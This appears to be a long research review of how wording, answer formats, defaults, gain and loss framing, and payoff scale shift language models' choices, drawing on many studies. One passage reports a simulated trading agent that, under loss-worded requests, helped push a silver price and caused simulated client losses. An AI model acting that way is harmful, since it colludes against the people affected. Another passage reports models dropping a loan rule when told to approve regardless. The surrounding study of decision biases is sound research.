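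Bias was largest on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided, and Buchanan and Foster found the same pattern for order effects in investment choices. Huang's explanation uses the formula

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s),

where σ converts log-odds into a probability, θ is the model's stance, m is the pull of the answer format, and s measures how gradually choices change with stance. If θ is far from zero, both shares are close to 0% or 100% and even a large m makes little difference. A small average bias can therefore mean that the questions were too easy. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had little word bias even though it was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas, which is good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small average bias, but it was close to undecided on only three.

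Huang measured stance separately by asking for ratings, for example from 0 to 10, with varied scales and wordings. Equivalent rating questions gave stances that typically differed by 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, much less than the largest yes-no biases. For the median model setting, sampling noise accounted for only 9.8% of the variation between equivalent rating questions. Letting models answer in their own words also worked well. Two judge models from different developers agreed on the chosen action in 99.3% of the answers they both scored, and the choices had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings.

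### Blank lines, synonyms and a price change

*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) compares small edits with a change in a product's price, which ought to matter. The paper first appeared in March 2024, but the current version tests four newer models: Qwen 3.8 27B, Muse Glimmer, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 12B. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, so Mohammadi could read their answer probabilities directly and avoid sampling noise.

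In the main example, a model chooses between a $200 flight that takes five hours and a $350 flight that takes two. Adding four invisible characters after the question raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 44% to 53%. Five blank lines lowered Gemma 4 12B's from 92% to 59%. Mohammadi picked these cases as illustrations, but for three of the four models, extra blank lines changed the probabilities on all 16 versions of the flight question.

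The effect of one change depends on which others have been made. Raising the cheaper flight's price by $150 lowered Muse Glimmer's log-odds of choosing it by 3.25 under the original wording, but by only 2.50 after ten edits to the wording and layout. Mohammadi divides the combined effect among the changes using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each change's contribution over every possible order. Treating the ten edits as a single change leaves two possible orders, so the price increase gets the average of −3.25 and −2.50, or about −2.9, and the edits get the rest of the combined effect.

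The full audit treats the ten edits separately, so with the price change there are eleven changes and 2¹¹ = 2,048 versions of each question. The edits include replacing "Flight" with "Option", changing commas to semicolons and adding a blank line. For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the 16 flight questions. For the two Gemma models, the price change received more credit on three quarters of the questions. These totals ignore direction, so two edits that cancel each other out still add to the edits' total.

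Mohammadi also divides the credit for a single prompt among its words. In the main example, the prices and travel times received only 11.2% of the credit for Muse Glimmer's answer, less than the instruction to reply with "A" or "B". This figure is easy to overinterpret because it depends on how the researcher divides the prompt. For Qwen, the median share for prices and travel times was 19% when each of the 49 pieces counted separately, and 65% when all the other words were grouped into one piece. Whenever one flight was better on one attribute and no worse on the other, all four models gave it a probability above 90%, so they were clearly using the prices and times.

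The most useful test for framing research added the word "only", as in "costs only $200". In the original wording, this raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 44% to 53%, the same change that the four invisible characters had produced. Mohammadi then added "only" to all 1,024 combinations of the ten edits. It raised the probability in 347 versions, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248, with an average effect close to zero. Someone who tested just the original wording would have reported a framing effect that most other wordings did not reproduce. "Only" had a more consistent effect on the two Gemma models, making them less likely to choose the cheaper flight in nearly every version, which is the opposite of what the word is meant to do.

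### Rewording the whole question

Companies and researchers often use language models as judges that score other models' answers. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewording the judge's instructions changes the scores. They had a model write four paraphrases of the original instructions for each of several kinds of judgement, such as whether a reply is understandable. Human reviewers checked that the meaning was the same. Five models then scored the same material under all five wordings, at a temperature close to zero.

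Subasic and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 across five runs with a fixed prompt. They report that it fell to 0.24 across the rewordings, but their detailed results by model and type of judgement average 0.40, which is still a large fall. Ten human annotators who worked with the same paraphrases had a kappa of 0.80.

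The low temperature makes the contrast look sharper, because the model keeps giving the same score even when two scores are nearly tied, until a rewording changes which one it picks. With a fixed prompt and a temperature of 0.7, kappa was only 0.39. Rewording therefore changed the scores about as much as ordinary sampling did, if 0.40 is the right figure to compare. However, averaging over more runs of the same prompt reduces only the sampling variation, not the effect of wording.

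Average kappa also differed by type of judgement: it was 0.69 for checking whether an answer followed from the evidence and 0.26 for rating the overall quality of a dialogue. Models seem to be more stable when the question has a clearer answer, which is a reason to expect answers in studies of preference to vary a lot with the prompt.

Blumer and colleagues tested models' preferences with 50 versions of the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" They used each version for 200 pairs of items in both orders, making 20,000 comparisons per model and topic. For each wording, they calculated how often the model chose a certain kind of option, such as the first in the list or the higher number. If the true rate were 50% and the 400 comparisons per wording were independent, chance alone would give these rates a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points.

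They used Levene's test, which checks whether two sets of numbers vary by the same amount, to compare the actual spread with the spread expected from luck. The actual spread was significantly larger in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and topic, all except Gemini 3 Flash's choices of names and of numbers. Wording usually had a real but modest effect, accounting for 1% to 20% of the variance in win rates.

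Some of that effect comes from rewordings that are not quite neutral. "Which one would you put first?" led Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose names in alphabetical order, which is a reasonable reading of the question. Other cases have no such explanation. For example, "Please identify your preferred option" also gave unusual results, although it seems to ask the same thing as the original.

### When the model matters more than the prompt

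Changing the model can affect answers more than changing the prompt. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open-weight models to state the probability that a traveller would fly to each of 300 US airports. They compared the answers using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and rises as they differ more. Switching between sizes of Llama model produced divergences of 0.36 to 0.50, while changing the prompt produced divergences of 0.13 to 0.33.

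Those prompt changes described the traveller, including age and education, and the departure airport, so they gave the model new information. The researchers tested neutral changes separately, using five paraphrases and 15 random orders of the airport list. Summary measures of the answers typically varied by about 10% of their average, and Chicago O'Hare stayed among the five most likely destinations in every order. This supports the claim that the choice of model matters more than neutral wording, at least for this task, and fits Messing's finding that the choice of rating model mattered far more than prompt wording in safety ratings. The claim is weaker for similar models, because the gap between the two largest Llama models was not clearly bigger than the largest prompt effects.

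Prompt variation is a more direct threat to a study of framing than variation between models. A frame effect is measured by giving the same model two prompts, so it can result from differences in their wording but not from differences between models.

### Defaults and highlighting

A default option, unlike a blank line, might convey advice, because a reader can reasonably take a preselected choice on a form as a recommendation. A model that follows the default may be using that information, so a change in its choices does not necessarily violate description invariance.

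*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) compared 14 models with people in a game where players choose a basket of prizes. The values of the prizes are hidden, but players can spend points to reveal them before choosing. In some rounds, the game offered a default basket at the start. People chose that basket 51% of the time without the offer and 88% with it. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini accepted the default basket every time.

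Accepting the default was often a good decision, because it was the basket with the most prizes, ignoring how much each type was worth. People's average score rose from 161 to 175 points when they had a default, and nearly all the models scored 175 to 179. The high acceptance rates alone are therefore weak evidence of a mistake.

Random suggestions are a better test, although the game also revealed one valuable prize in the suggested basket for free. People accepted suggestions made at the start of a round 35% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The highlighting test changed the display but also lowered the points needed to reveal one type of prize from 3 to 1. When that type was not the most valuable, people still looked there first 57% of the time, compared with 100% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

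At their standard reasoning settings, GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people in any of these three tests. But in the game with defaults, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much to run at low reasoning as at minimal reasoning, and more than 100 times as much at medium.

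## Gain and loss wording in risky decisions

The best-known explanation of the disease problem is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people value changes from a reference point, the outcome they treat as neutral, rather than final outcomes as in expected utility theory. Wording can move the reference point. In the usual account, which Claus sets out, "200 people will be saved" suggests a starting point at which nobody is saved, so the 200 count as a gain, while "400 people will die" suggests a starting point at which nobody dies, so the 400 count as a loss.

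### How prospect theory explains the reversal

Prospect theory also assumes that each additional life saved or lost matters less than the one before. The square root has this property, so it can stand in for the theory's value curve:

| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | √200 ≈ 14.1 | 1/3 × √600 ≈ 8.2 | Sure option |
| Deaths | −√400 = −20 | 2/3 × −√600 ≈ −16.3 | Gamble |

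The first row applies the earlier calculation to survivors. In the second, losing 600 people is less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so the gamble that might lose nobody is worth taking. The result is risk aversion for gains and risk-seeking for losses.

The theory also includes loss aversion, which means that a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. The ratio is written as λ, and the classic estimate for people is about 2.25. Loss aversion matters for bets that mix gains with losses, such as a coin toss to win or lose $100. It does not explain the disease problem, because λ multiplies both figures in the second row, so the gamble still has the higher value.

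Language models show little loss aversion. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* puts the loss-aversion coefficient λ between 0.88 and 1.59, depending on the model. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) reports values above 1 for some models and below 1 for others, and finds that prospect theory fits larger models better overall. Framing effects can still be large without loss aversion, because the reversal in the table requires only a curved value function.

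The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, which offers a sure option and a gamble. A test of attribute framing describes one feature of a thing in positive or negative terms and asks how good the thing is. Claus's example is a yoghurt that is 90% fat free or contains 10% fat. People tend to prefer the positive label, but the prediction that losses encourage gambling does not apply because there is no gamble. Loss wording can therefore push choices in different directions in the two kinds of test.

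### Six models, with and without more information

All four scenarios in Chandramouli and Gernand's study put 600 units at risk, such as people or hectares of forest, and none has a correct answer. The safe option keeps 200 units for certain, and the risky option keeps either all or none. In the outbreak and storm scenarios, the chance of keeping everything is 1 in 3, so the options have equal expected values. In the other two, the chance is unknown but "plausibly between 10% and 50%", so the risky option's expected value could be anywhere from 60 to 300 units.

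The models answered with a single letter, either immediately or after reading up to two, three or four of seven information cards. Each card had a title, such as "Cost", "Benefits" or "Worst case", and one line about each option. The models had to pick cards by title before seeing their contents. The table gives the results for the original and mirrored scenarios, with effects in percentage points calculated before rounding.

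| Model | Safe choices, no cards: gain / loss wording | Frame effect, no cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

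Without cards, every model moved in the direction that prospect theory predicts, by 27 to 79 points. Four of them reversed their preference.

In every model, the effect was smaller with two cards than with none, but the size of the drop varied greatly. Some of the drop may be due to the format of the conversation rather than the information, because models without cards answered in one turn, while models with cards first had an exchange about which ones to open. Comparing two cards with four avoids this problem. From two cards to four, the effect fell by between 6.7 and 12.5 points in four models, but it grew by 8 in Qwen3 and by 30 in GPT-4o-mini, where it became larger than it was without cards.

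The cards also favour the safe option, since only the benefits card gives a reason to gamble. Most of the others mention drawbacks such as delays, unknown side effects or wider damage if the gamble fails, and the models mostly opened the cards on reliability and the worst case. Almost every answer with cards was already safe under gain wording, so a general push towards safety could raise the share of safe choices only under loss wording. That would shrink the gap even if the model were just as sensitive to wording as before. Chandramouli and Gernand suggest this may explain the decline. It can't explain the results for GPT-4o-mini, whose safe choices under loss wording fell from 60% with two cards to 34% with four, even though the extra cards gave it more reasons to play safe.

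The mirrored scenarios changed the conclusion for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. On the original scenarios, both models had effects of 0 to 2 points whenever they could read cards, so without the mirrored scenarios, information would have appeared to remove the effect. On the mirrored ones, the effects with two cards were still 22 and 29 points. Nearly all of this came from the "400 people will die" version of the outbreak scenario. Across the runs with cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option there 73% of the time and GPT-4o 66%, compared with at least 96% in every other scenario. This version closely resembles the published disease problem, so the models may have reproduced a pattern from their training data. They may also have reacted to the mention of deaths. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test either explanation.

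They also gave the original scenarios to 198 students. When the students opened at most one card before deciding, they chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. There was no clear difference when they opened more cards. This is weak evidence that reading reduces framing effects in people, because the students chose how much to read. They also saw each topic in only one frame, and the loss scenarios always came last, when they were opening fewer cards.

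All six models answered without a reasoning stage, so the findings may not apply to reasoning models. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models and found that gain and loss wording affected the choices of conversational models but not those of reasoning models.

### Advice about a single risky plan

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 questions in which a user describes one plan and asks whether to go ahead. The questions cover health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one, the user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. A neutral version states the "estimated probability of a positive outcome". The researchers also varied the chance of success from 20% to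 80%. Seven models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

In 6,644 matched triplets with valid answers to all three versions, the recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions 32.4% of the time. Of these changes, 98% were to or from "uncertain", and direct reversals between "yes" and "no" occurred in 0.63% of all triplets. GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation most often (63%) and Qwen3-VL-235B least often (22%).

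Sampling noise explains only a small part of this. For three of the models, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and ran each version three times. Repeated answers to the same version disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for answers to opposite versions. But all the models ran at temperature zero, so the flip rate does not show how strongly the wording influenced them.

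Most answers that changed became more cautious under loss wording. The most common change, in 1,301 cases, was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. Another 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". Together these make up 92% of all changes. In Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios, loss wording made models gamble more, but here it made them advise against taking a risk.

These findings are compatible because the questions have different structures. In the outbreak question, the loss wording applies to both options, so the safe one becomes a certain loss. In the startup question, it applies only to the plan, and the question omits what happens if the user stays out. This is closer to attribute framing, where a negative label makes the thing it describes look worse. The outbreak results therefore don't show that models take more risks under loss wording in general.

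Loss wording also led the models to rate the plans as riskier, by an average of 0.29 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The difference was 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% and 0.11 when it was 80%. This may be because loss wording turns a 20% chance of success into a larger number, an 80% chance of failure. Three annotators who did not know which version each answer came from also judged that answers to the loss version presented the plan as riskier and gave more direct guidance.

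Zhang and colleagues tested two remedies on the conversational versions. The first, probability canonicalization, rewrites the question before the model sees it so that one sentence gives the chances of both success and failure. The share of recommendations that changed fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. The second keeps the original wording but tells the model to identify both probabilities and ignore whether the question is phrased positively or negatively. With this instruction, 22.8% still changed.

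In the first result, canonicalization turns the gain and loss versions into the same sentence, so any remaining disagreement must be noise, and 6.7% is close to the 7.1% noise floor. The result is less impressive than it looks because the model is still as sensitive to wording as before. Canonicalization is still useful in practice, for example in software that can rewrite users' questions, but the result does not show that the resulting advice is good. The rewritten sentence also always puts success first, which may itself influence the model's choices.

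The instruction is a real test of the models, since the two versions still differ. However, the test may understate what they can do, because the required answer format puts the recommendation before the explanation. A model without a separate reasoning stage must therefore make its recommendation before it can write down the two probabilities.

### When the choice stays the same but the probabilities move

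Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe, makes quick decisions for other software. It returns a probability for each option and picks the highest, without writing any text. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, gave it a classic framing problem and their own adapted version. Both versions offered a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble with the same expected value. They collected 500 responses to each version in each frame, half with the sure option listed first.

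On the classic problem, switching from gain to loss wording rarely changed Jev's choice but greatly lowered the probability it gave the sure option. Jev chose that option every time under gain wording and 97% of the time under loss wording, a much smaller change than the one among people. Its average probability for the gamble, however, rose by 34.3 points. Jev's reported confidence, which for two options is twice the higher probability minus one, fell from about 90% to between 16% and 25%. By that formula, the probability of the sure option fell from about 95% to about 60%, which still left it the more likely choice.

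This is the same loss of information as at temperature zero, and it can matter to anyone who uses the probabilities. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer service system that handles a request automatically if the probability is at least 80% and otherwise sends it to a person. A fall from 83% to 77% would send the request to a person, even though the preferred answer would be the same.

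In the adapted problem, Jev chose the sure option in all 1,000 responses. This time, loss wording lowered the probability Jev assigned to the gamble by 10.7 points, the opposite of the human pattern. The effect had the same sign in both answer orders, so order bias doesn't explain it. Running each prompt hundreds of times made the error margins very narrow, but the two scenarios produced opposite effects, and two are too few to show which effect is more typical. The classic problem may also be unrepresentative because it is so famous. Jev answered a well-known probability puzzle correctly in all 500 responses, but got an adapted version wrong in all 500.

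### Older models and other settings

Bini and colleagues asked twelve models six questions about preferences, including a pair in which someone either receives 1,000 and then faces a gain or receives 2,000 and then faces a loss. The other questions covered different departures from expected utility. Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six questions, Claude 3 Opus to four, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to three. On questions about beliefs, such as estimating probabilities, larger and newer models gave more rational answers. The newest models in the study date from 2024, so this trend may not extend to current ones.

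Bini and colleagues also score only the cautious choice in both the gain and loss versions as rational. They put choosing the gamble in both versions in the category "other", although it is just as consistent, since expected utility allows a taste for risk. To reduce the biases, they told the models to think like a rational investor who follows expected utility. This made the answers only modestly more rational, and adding useful information to the instruction did not reduce the biases.

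Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested whether the setting affects risky choices. Five models chose between a certain half-point, a 50% chance of one point and a 25% chance of two points, all with an expected value of 0.5. The points stood for things such as territory, market share or a lead in a championship game. The table shows how often the five models together chose either of the two risky options, as a share of all choices.

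| Scenario | Gain version | Loss version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 11% | 92% | +81 |
| Border dispute | 33% | 75% | +42 |
| Maritime crisis | 45% | 76% | +30 |
| Business merger | 38% | 34% | −3 |
| Trade route | 18% | 12% | −6 |
| Career change | 57% | 12% | −45 |

The two biggest differences came from the sport and career scenarios, and they have opposite signs. Payne concludes that military scenarios produce far larger effects than civilian ones, which is true when they are compared with the merger and the trade dispute, but not with sport and careers.

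Many of these differences are not frame effects, because the facts change along with the wording. In the gain version of the championship scenario, the score is tied with two minutes left, but in the loss version the team is 15 points behind, so a guaranteed half-point is useless. GPT-4o gave this reason for taking the biggest gamble. In the loss version of the career scenario, the person's industry is collapsing, which makes a guaranteed job more attractive. These changes in the facts may also explain why Payne found no consistent difference between models with and without extended reasoning, since a model that reasons carefully should respond to them.

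Payne then replaced the stories with mathematical notation and gave the problems to GPT-4o and o3. They declared the options equal in 396 of 400 answers. When they had to choose, they took the certain half-point in every valid answer, whichever version they saw. Payne infers that the bias comes from the language of the stories, but the test removed the losses as well as the language. The "loss" version starts from a negative number, and every outcome is either an improvement or no change. The notation also defines the value of a change as equal to its size, which makes anyone who follows it indifferent between the options.

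*A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026) studied a model over a long task instead of a single choice. Gemma 3 12B played a silver trader at Deutsche Bank in a simulation based on a real price-fixing case. A trader at another bank repeatedly asked it to help push the price, which could trigger clients' automatic sell orders and cost them money. With neutral wording, the agent traded in the requested direction after 3 of 60 requests (5%). It did so after 25% of requests with loss wording and 10% with gain wording, though the gain result was not significantly different from neutral. Simulated losses to clients rose from $0.76 million under neutral wording to $1.77 million under loss wording.

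Each condition had only ten simulated episodes, and trading in the requested direction does not prove that the agent meant to collude. The wordings also differ in content. The neutral request was "Can you help me push silver down?", and the loss version added that both desks would be "underwater" if the price stayed up. The agent held no silver then, so its account showed no such loss. The result is evidence that talk of losses can be persuasive, which matters for safety, but it is not a violation of description invariance.

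At the other extreme, Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, found that stories of hardship had almost no effect on decisions governed by explicit rules. In one case, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672, but the minimum is 680. The researchers added either a moving story of hardship or a neutral passage of about the same length. Across eight models and three fields, the story changed approvals by a Cohen's h of 0.003. Cohen's h compares two proportions on a transformed scale, and near 50% a value of 0.003 is a difference of about 0.15 percentage points. Chun and Elkins cite values of 0.3 to 0.8 for people in comparable situations.

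"Framing" here means an irrelevant emotional story rather than gain or loss wording, so the result doesn't contradict the others. The rule also determines the answer, while the disease problem leaves the choice open. Huang found that answer-format bias was largest when a model was nearly undecided, and a model has little reason to be undecided when a credit score is below the minimum. However, seven of the eight models reversed their decisions when the prompt told them to approve regardless.

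### Does "200 saved" mean "at least 200"?

Everyday speech supports reading "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Someone who says "I have $20" when a friend needs to borrow that amount may well have more. "400 people will die" can likewise mean that at least 400 will die. On that reading, the same programme sounds worse, and the reader has a good reason to gamble.

The psychologist David Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% of people chose the sure option when they read about lives saved and 26% when they read about deaths. With "exactly", the shares were 59% and 43%, so the effect was half as large. But each group had only about 38 people. *Exactly*, a post by Joe and Leif (2013) on the blog Data Colada, describes a repeat of the experiment with about 98 people per group, in which a strong effect remained despite the added word. Walch also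 found a significant effect with the German equivalent of "exactly". "At most" reversed the effect, which makes sense, since saving at most 200 people is worse than saving 200, and losing at most 400 is better than losing 400.

The information in the two descriptions clearly matters. DeKay (2024) combined nine gain descriptions with nine loss descriptions, for 81 possible pairs, and found that the choice of pair could change both the size and the direction of the effect. In most pairs the two descriptions gave different information, but the effect was also significant in many of the nine pairs where they gave the same information. For people, the "at least" reading therefore seems to explain only part of the effect.

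Chandramouli and Gernand's cards can test whether the "at least" reading fully explains the frame effect in models. In the outbreak topic, the safe option guarantees 200 people saved on the benefits card and leaves 400 not saved on the worst-case card. Since only 600 are at risk, the two cards together give the exact outcome, as do the cards for the other topics. If the "at least" reading were the whole explanation, the frame effect should disappear once a model has opened both cards.

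Reading both halves of the outcome did not remove the framing effect in GPT-4o-mini. With a limit of four cards, and counting all versions of the scenarios, this model opened the worst-case card in 95% of its 480 runs and the benefits card in 86%, so at most about 95 runs lacked one of the two. It took the gamble about 140 times under loss wording and never under gain wording, so at least 45 or so of those gambles came after it had read both cards. The other models' results are harder to interpret. Their smaller effects could mean that the cards cleared up an ambiguity, or that the cards pushed the models towards the safe option. A better test would state both halves of the outcome in the scenario itself, under both wordings, and add no other information.

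When Zhang and colleagues instructed models to identify both probabilities, 22.8% of recommendations still changed, about three times the noise floor. This supports the same conclusion, but less strongly, since the models may not have followed the instruction before answering.

Another objection is that a speaker's choice between two logically equivalent descriptions is informative, which psychologists call information leakage. A user who writes that a treatment has a 40% chance of not working may be worried about it, and one who mentions the 60% chance of success may be leaning towards it. A human adviser would notice the difference and could reasonably respond to it. The changes in Zhang and colleagues' study fit this account well, because loss wording made the models more cautious about the plan. Most of the questions also left out the user's attitude to risk, so the wording was one of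 the few clues to it.

Stating both halves does not answer this objection. The cards make clear how many people die, but someone still chose to mention the deaths at the start of the scenario. A study could test for leakage by telling the model that a computer chose the wording at random. The effect should shrink if the model had been drawing conclusions about the speaker. A null result would be hard to interpret, though, because Brucks and Toubia found that telling models the answer order was random did not remove their order bias.

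Leakage is also a better defence of framing effects in some uses than in others. It applies when a worried patient chooses their own words, but not when hospital software fills in the same template for every patient. In the template, the choice between survival and mortality rates carries no information about the individual case, so a model has no reason to change its recommendation because of it.

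## How payoffs are displayed: scale, units and outcome histories

A payoff can be shown in dollars or cents, and before or after adjusting for inflation, and its chances can be given as a stated probability or a list of past results. Some of these changes leave the decision problem the same, so description invariance applies to them as it does to gain and loss wording. Numerical payoffs also allow an unusually strict test, because in game theory multiplying every payoff by the same positive number should not change choices at all.

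### Why the scale should not matter, and when it can

A player's best reply is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what the other player is likely to do. Suppose the other player picks action j with probability qⱼ, and action i then pays uᵢⱼ. Action i is a best reply if, for every alternative action k,

Σ qⱼuᵢⱼ ≥ Σ qⱼuₖⱼ.

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change how a player's strategies rank against a given strategy of the other player. In a Nash equilibrium each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, so the equilibria stay the same too. Adding a constant to every payoff also leaves the rankings and equilibria unchanged.

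This proof assumes that the numbers are utilities, which already measure everything the player values. Amounts of money are not utilities, because an extra dollar matters less to someone who has more. Suppose someone has $10,000 and their utility is the logarithm of their wealth. They would choose a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $40, but a certain $40,000 over a 50% chance of $100,000. Both choices are consistent with expected utility, even though the second multiplies the payoffs in the first by 1,000.

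A story can also bring in considerations that the payoffs leave out. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects under interrogation each decide whether to cooperate with the other or defect by betraying them. Han and colleagues used these penalties, which each player should keep as low as possible:

| Your choice | Your penalty if your partner cooperates | Your penalty if your partner defects |
|---|---|---|
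| Cooperate | 2 | 10 |
| Defect | 0 | 6 |

Defecting gives a player a lower penalty whatever the partner does, although two defectors get 6 points each and two cooperators get only 2 each. In a single round, a player who cares only about their own penalty should therefore defect at any scale. Suppose instead that a player dislikes betraying someone as much as getting 3 extra penalty points. Betraying a cooperative partner saves only 2 points, so it is not worthwhile. If every penalty is multiplied by ten but the dislike stays equivalent to 3 points, betrayal saves 20 points and becomes worthwhile.

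Models respond to the story around a game. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that, with the payoffs fixed, cooperation was about 31 percentage points higher when the story was about friends sharing than when it was about business. The estimate covers three models and four games, but it is rough because it relies on rates reconstructed from earlier publications.

Random sampling can also make a model's choices depend on the scale of the payoffs. If a model's token scores were equal to the payoffs, multiplying the payoffs by ten would have the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. Choices that were close to 50–50 at a small scale would become nearly certain at a large one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model would defect more often as the penalties grow.

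### Five models at ten payoff scales

Han and colleagues tested Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3 235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Each model played ten-round games against a copy of itself, knowing the number of rounds and seeing all earlier moves. The researchers multiplied the penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000, so the largest number in the prompt ranged from 0.1 to 10,000. They combined these factors with five languages and four pairings of personas, and ran every combination ten times per model, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

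| Model | Lowest cooperation rate (factor) | Highest cooperation rate (factor) | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% (0.25) | 45.2% (1) | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% (100) | 49.4% (0.1) | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% (1,000) | 87.2% (0.25) | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% (0.01) | 68.0% (5) | 24.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% (0.01) | 91.0% (2) | 63.6 |

The permutation test described earlier shuffled the factors between games 2,000 times, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/2,001, or about 0.0005. Every model had this p-value except Claude, whose p-value was 0.0025. The researchers also ran a stricter test that shuffled the factors only among ten matched games, one at each scale, and all five ranges remained significant. When they repeated Gemini's games at four of the scales, its cooperation rates changed by at most 3.8 points.

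The scale of the penalties affected cooperation even in the opening round, before the players had any history to react to. Cooperation in that round varied across the scales by 76 points for Grok and 18 for Claude, although these ranges are noisier because they are based on fewer decisions.

None of the simple explanations fits all five models. GPT and Grok cooperated far more when payoffs were multiplied by 1,000 than by 0.01, although they should have defected more if larger payoffs only made choices less random. A fixed dislike of betrayal could explain why Gemini and Qwen cooperated less at the largest scale than at the smallest, but not why GPT and Grok cooperated more. Grok's cooperation rate fell from 88% at a factor of 10 to 65% at 100, then rose to 87% at 1,000, and this dip appeared in all five languages. Grok may be reacting to particular numbers as well as to their size.

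Small payoffs also look different because they have decimal points. When Han and colleagues gave Gemini penalties written with three decimal places instead of two, cooperation changed by about 1 point. Raising the factor from 0.1 to 1, with three decimals throughout, changed it by 9.6 points. The number of decimals therefore explains little of the effect in this model, but they did not test other formats, such as numbers written as words.

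### Opposite shifts disappear in the average

From the smallest payoff scale to the largest, cooperation rose by 59.1 points for Grok and 21.5 for GPT, fell by 11.0 for Gemini and 6.5 for Qwen, and barely changed for Claude. The average across models rose by 12.5 points, but no single model's rate rose by close to that amount. Across all ten scales, this average had a range of 15.4 points, compared with 24.9 for the typical model. Cooperation rates were negatively correlated in six of the ten pairs of models, so one model tended to cooperate more at the scales where the other cooperated less.

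A smaller, earlier study, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), found the same kind of disagreement when it tested three older models with payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. GPT-4o defected more as the payoffs shrank, while Mistral Large defected more as they grew.

The choice of scale can change which model looks more cooperative. When payoffs were multiplied by 0.01, Gemini cooperated 79% of the time and Grok 27%. When they were multiplied by 2, Gemini cooperated 71% of the time and Grok 91%. A benchmark that used only one of these scales would not show this reversal, and nothing in the theory of the game favours either scale.

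### Personas that backfire when the numbers are small

Han and colleagues told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The table shows the cooperation rate of the "cooperative" players minus that of the "selfish" players, in percentage points.

| Model | Factors 0.01 and 0.1 | Factors 0.25 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
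| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |

At the two smallest factors, where no number in the payoff matrix is greater than 1, "selfish" players cooperated more than "cooperative" ones in all five models. At the larger factors, "cooperative" players cooperated more in Claude and Gemini, the persona made almost no difference in GPT, and "selfish" players still cooperated more in Grok and Qwen.

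These reversals mean that Claude was far more sensitive to the scale than its 8-point range suggests. Half of the players had each persona, so each group's cooperation rate can be calculated from the published averages. When the factor rose from 0.1 to 0.25, cooperation rose from 26% to 47% among "cooperative" players and fell from 50% to 27% among "selfish" ones, so the overall rate moved by less than a point.

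Han and colleagues suggest that telling a model it is cooperative can make it defect because the word is ambiguous in an interrogation, where a suspect can also cooperate with the police. That might explain the results for Grok and Qwen, but not why Claude and Gemini reversed only at small scales.

Reading the penalties as rewards would produce the same reversal. A selfish player would then prefer the larger numbers, and cooperating gives 10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0. Huynh and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to maximise its penalties in Vietnamese games at a factor of 0.1. This is only a possible explanation, however, and the larger study did not test it.

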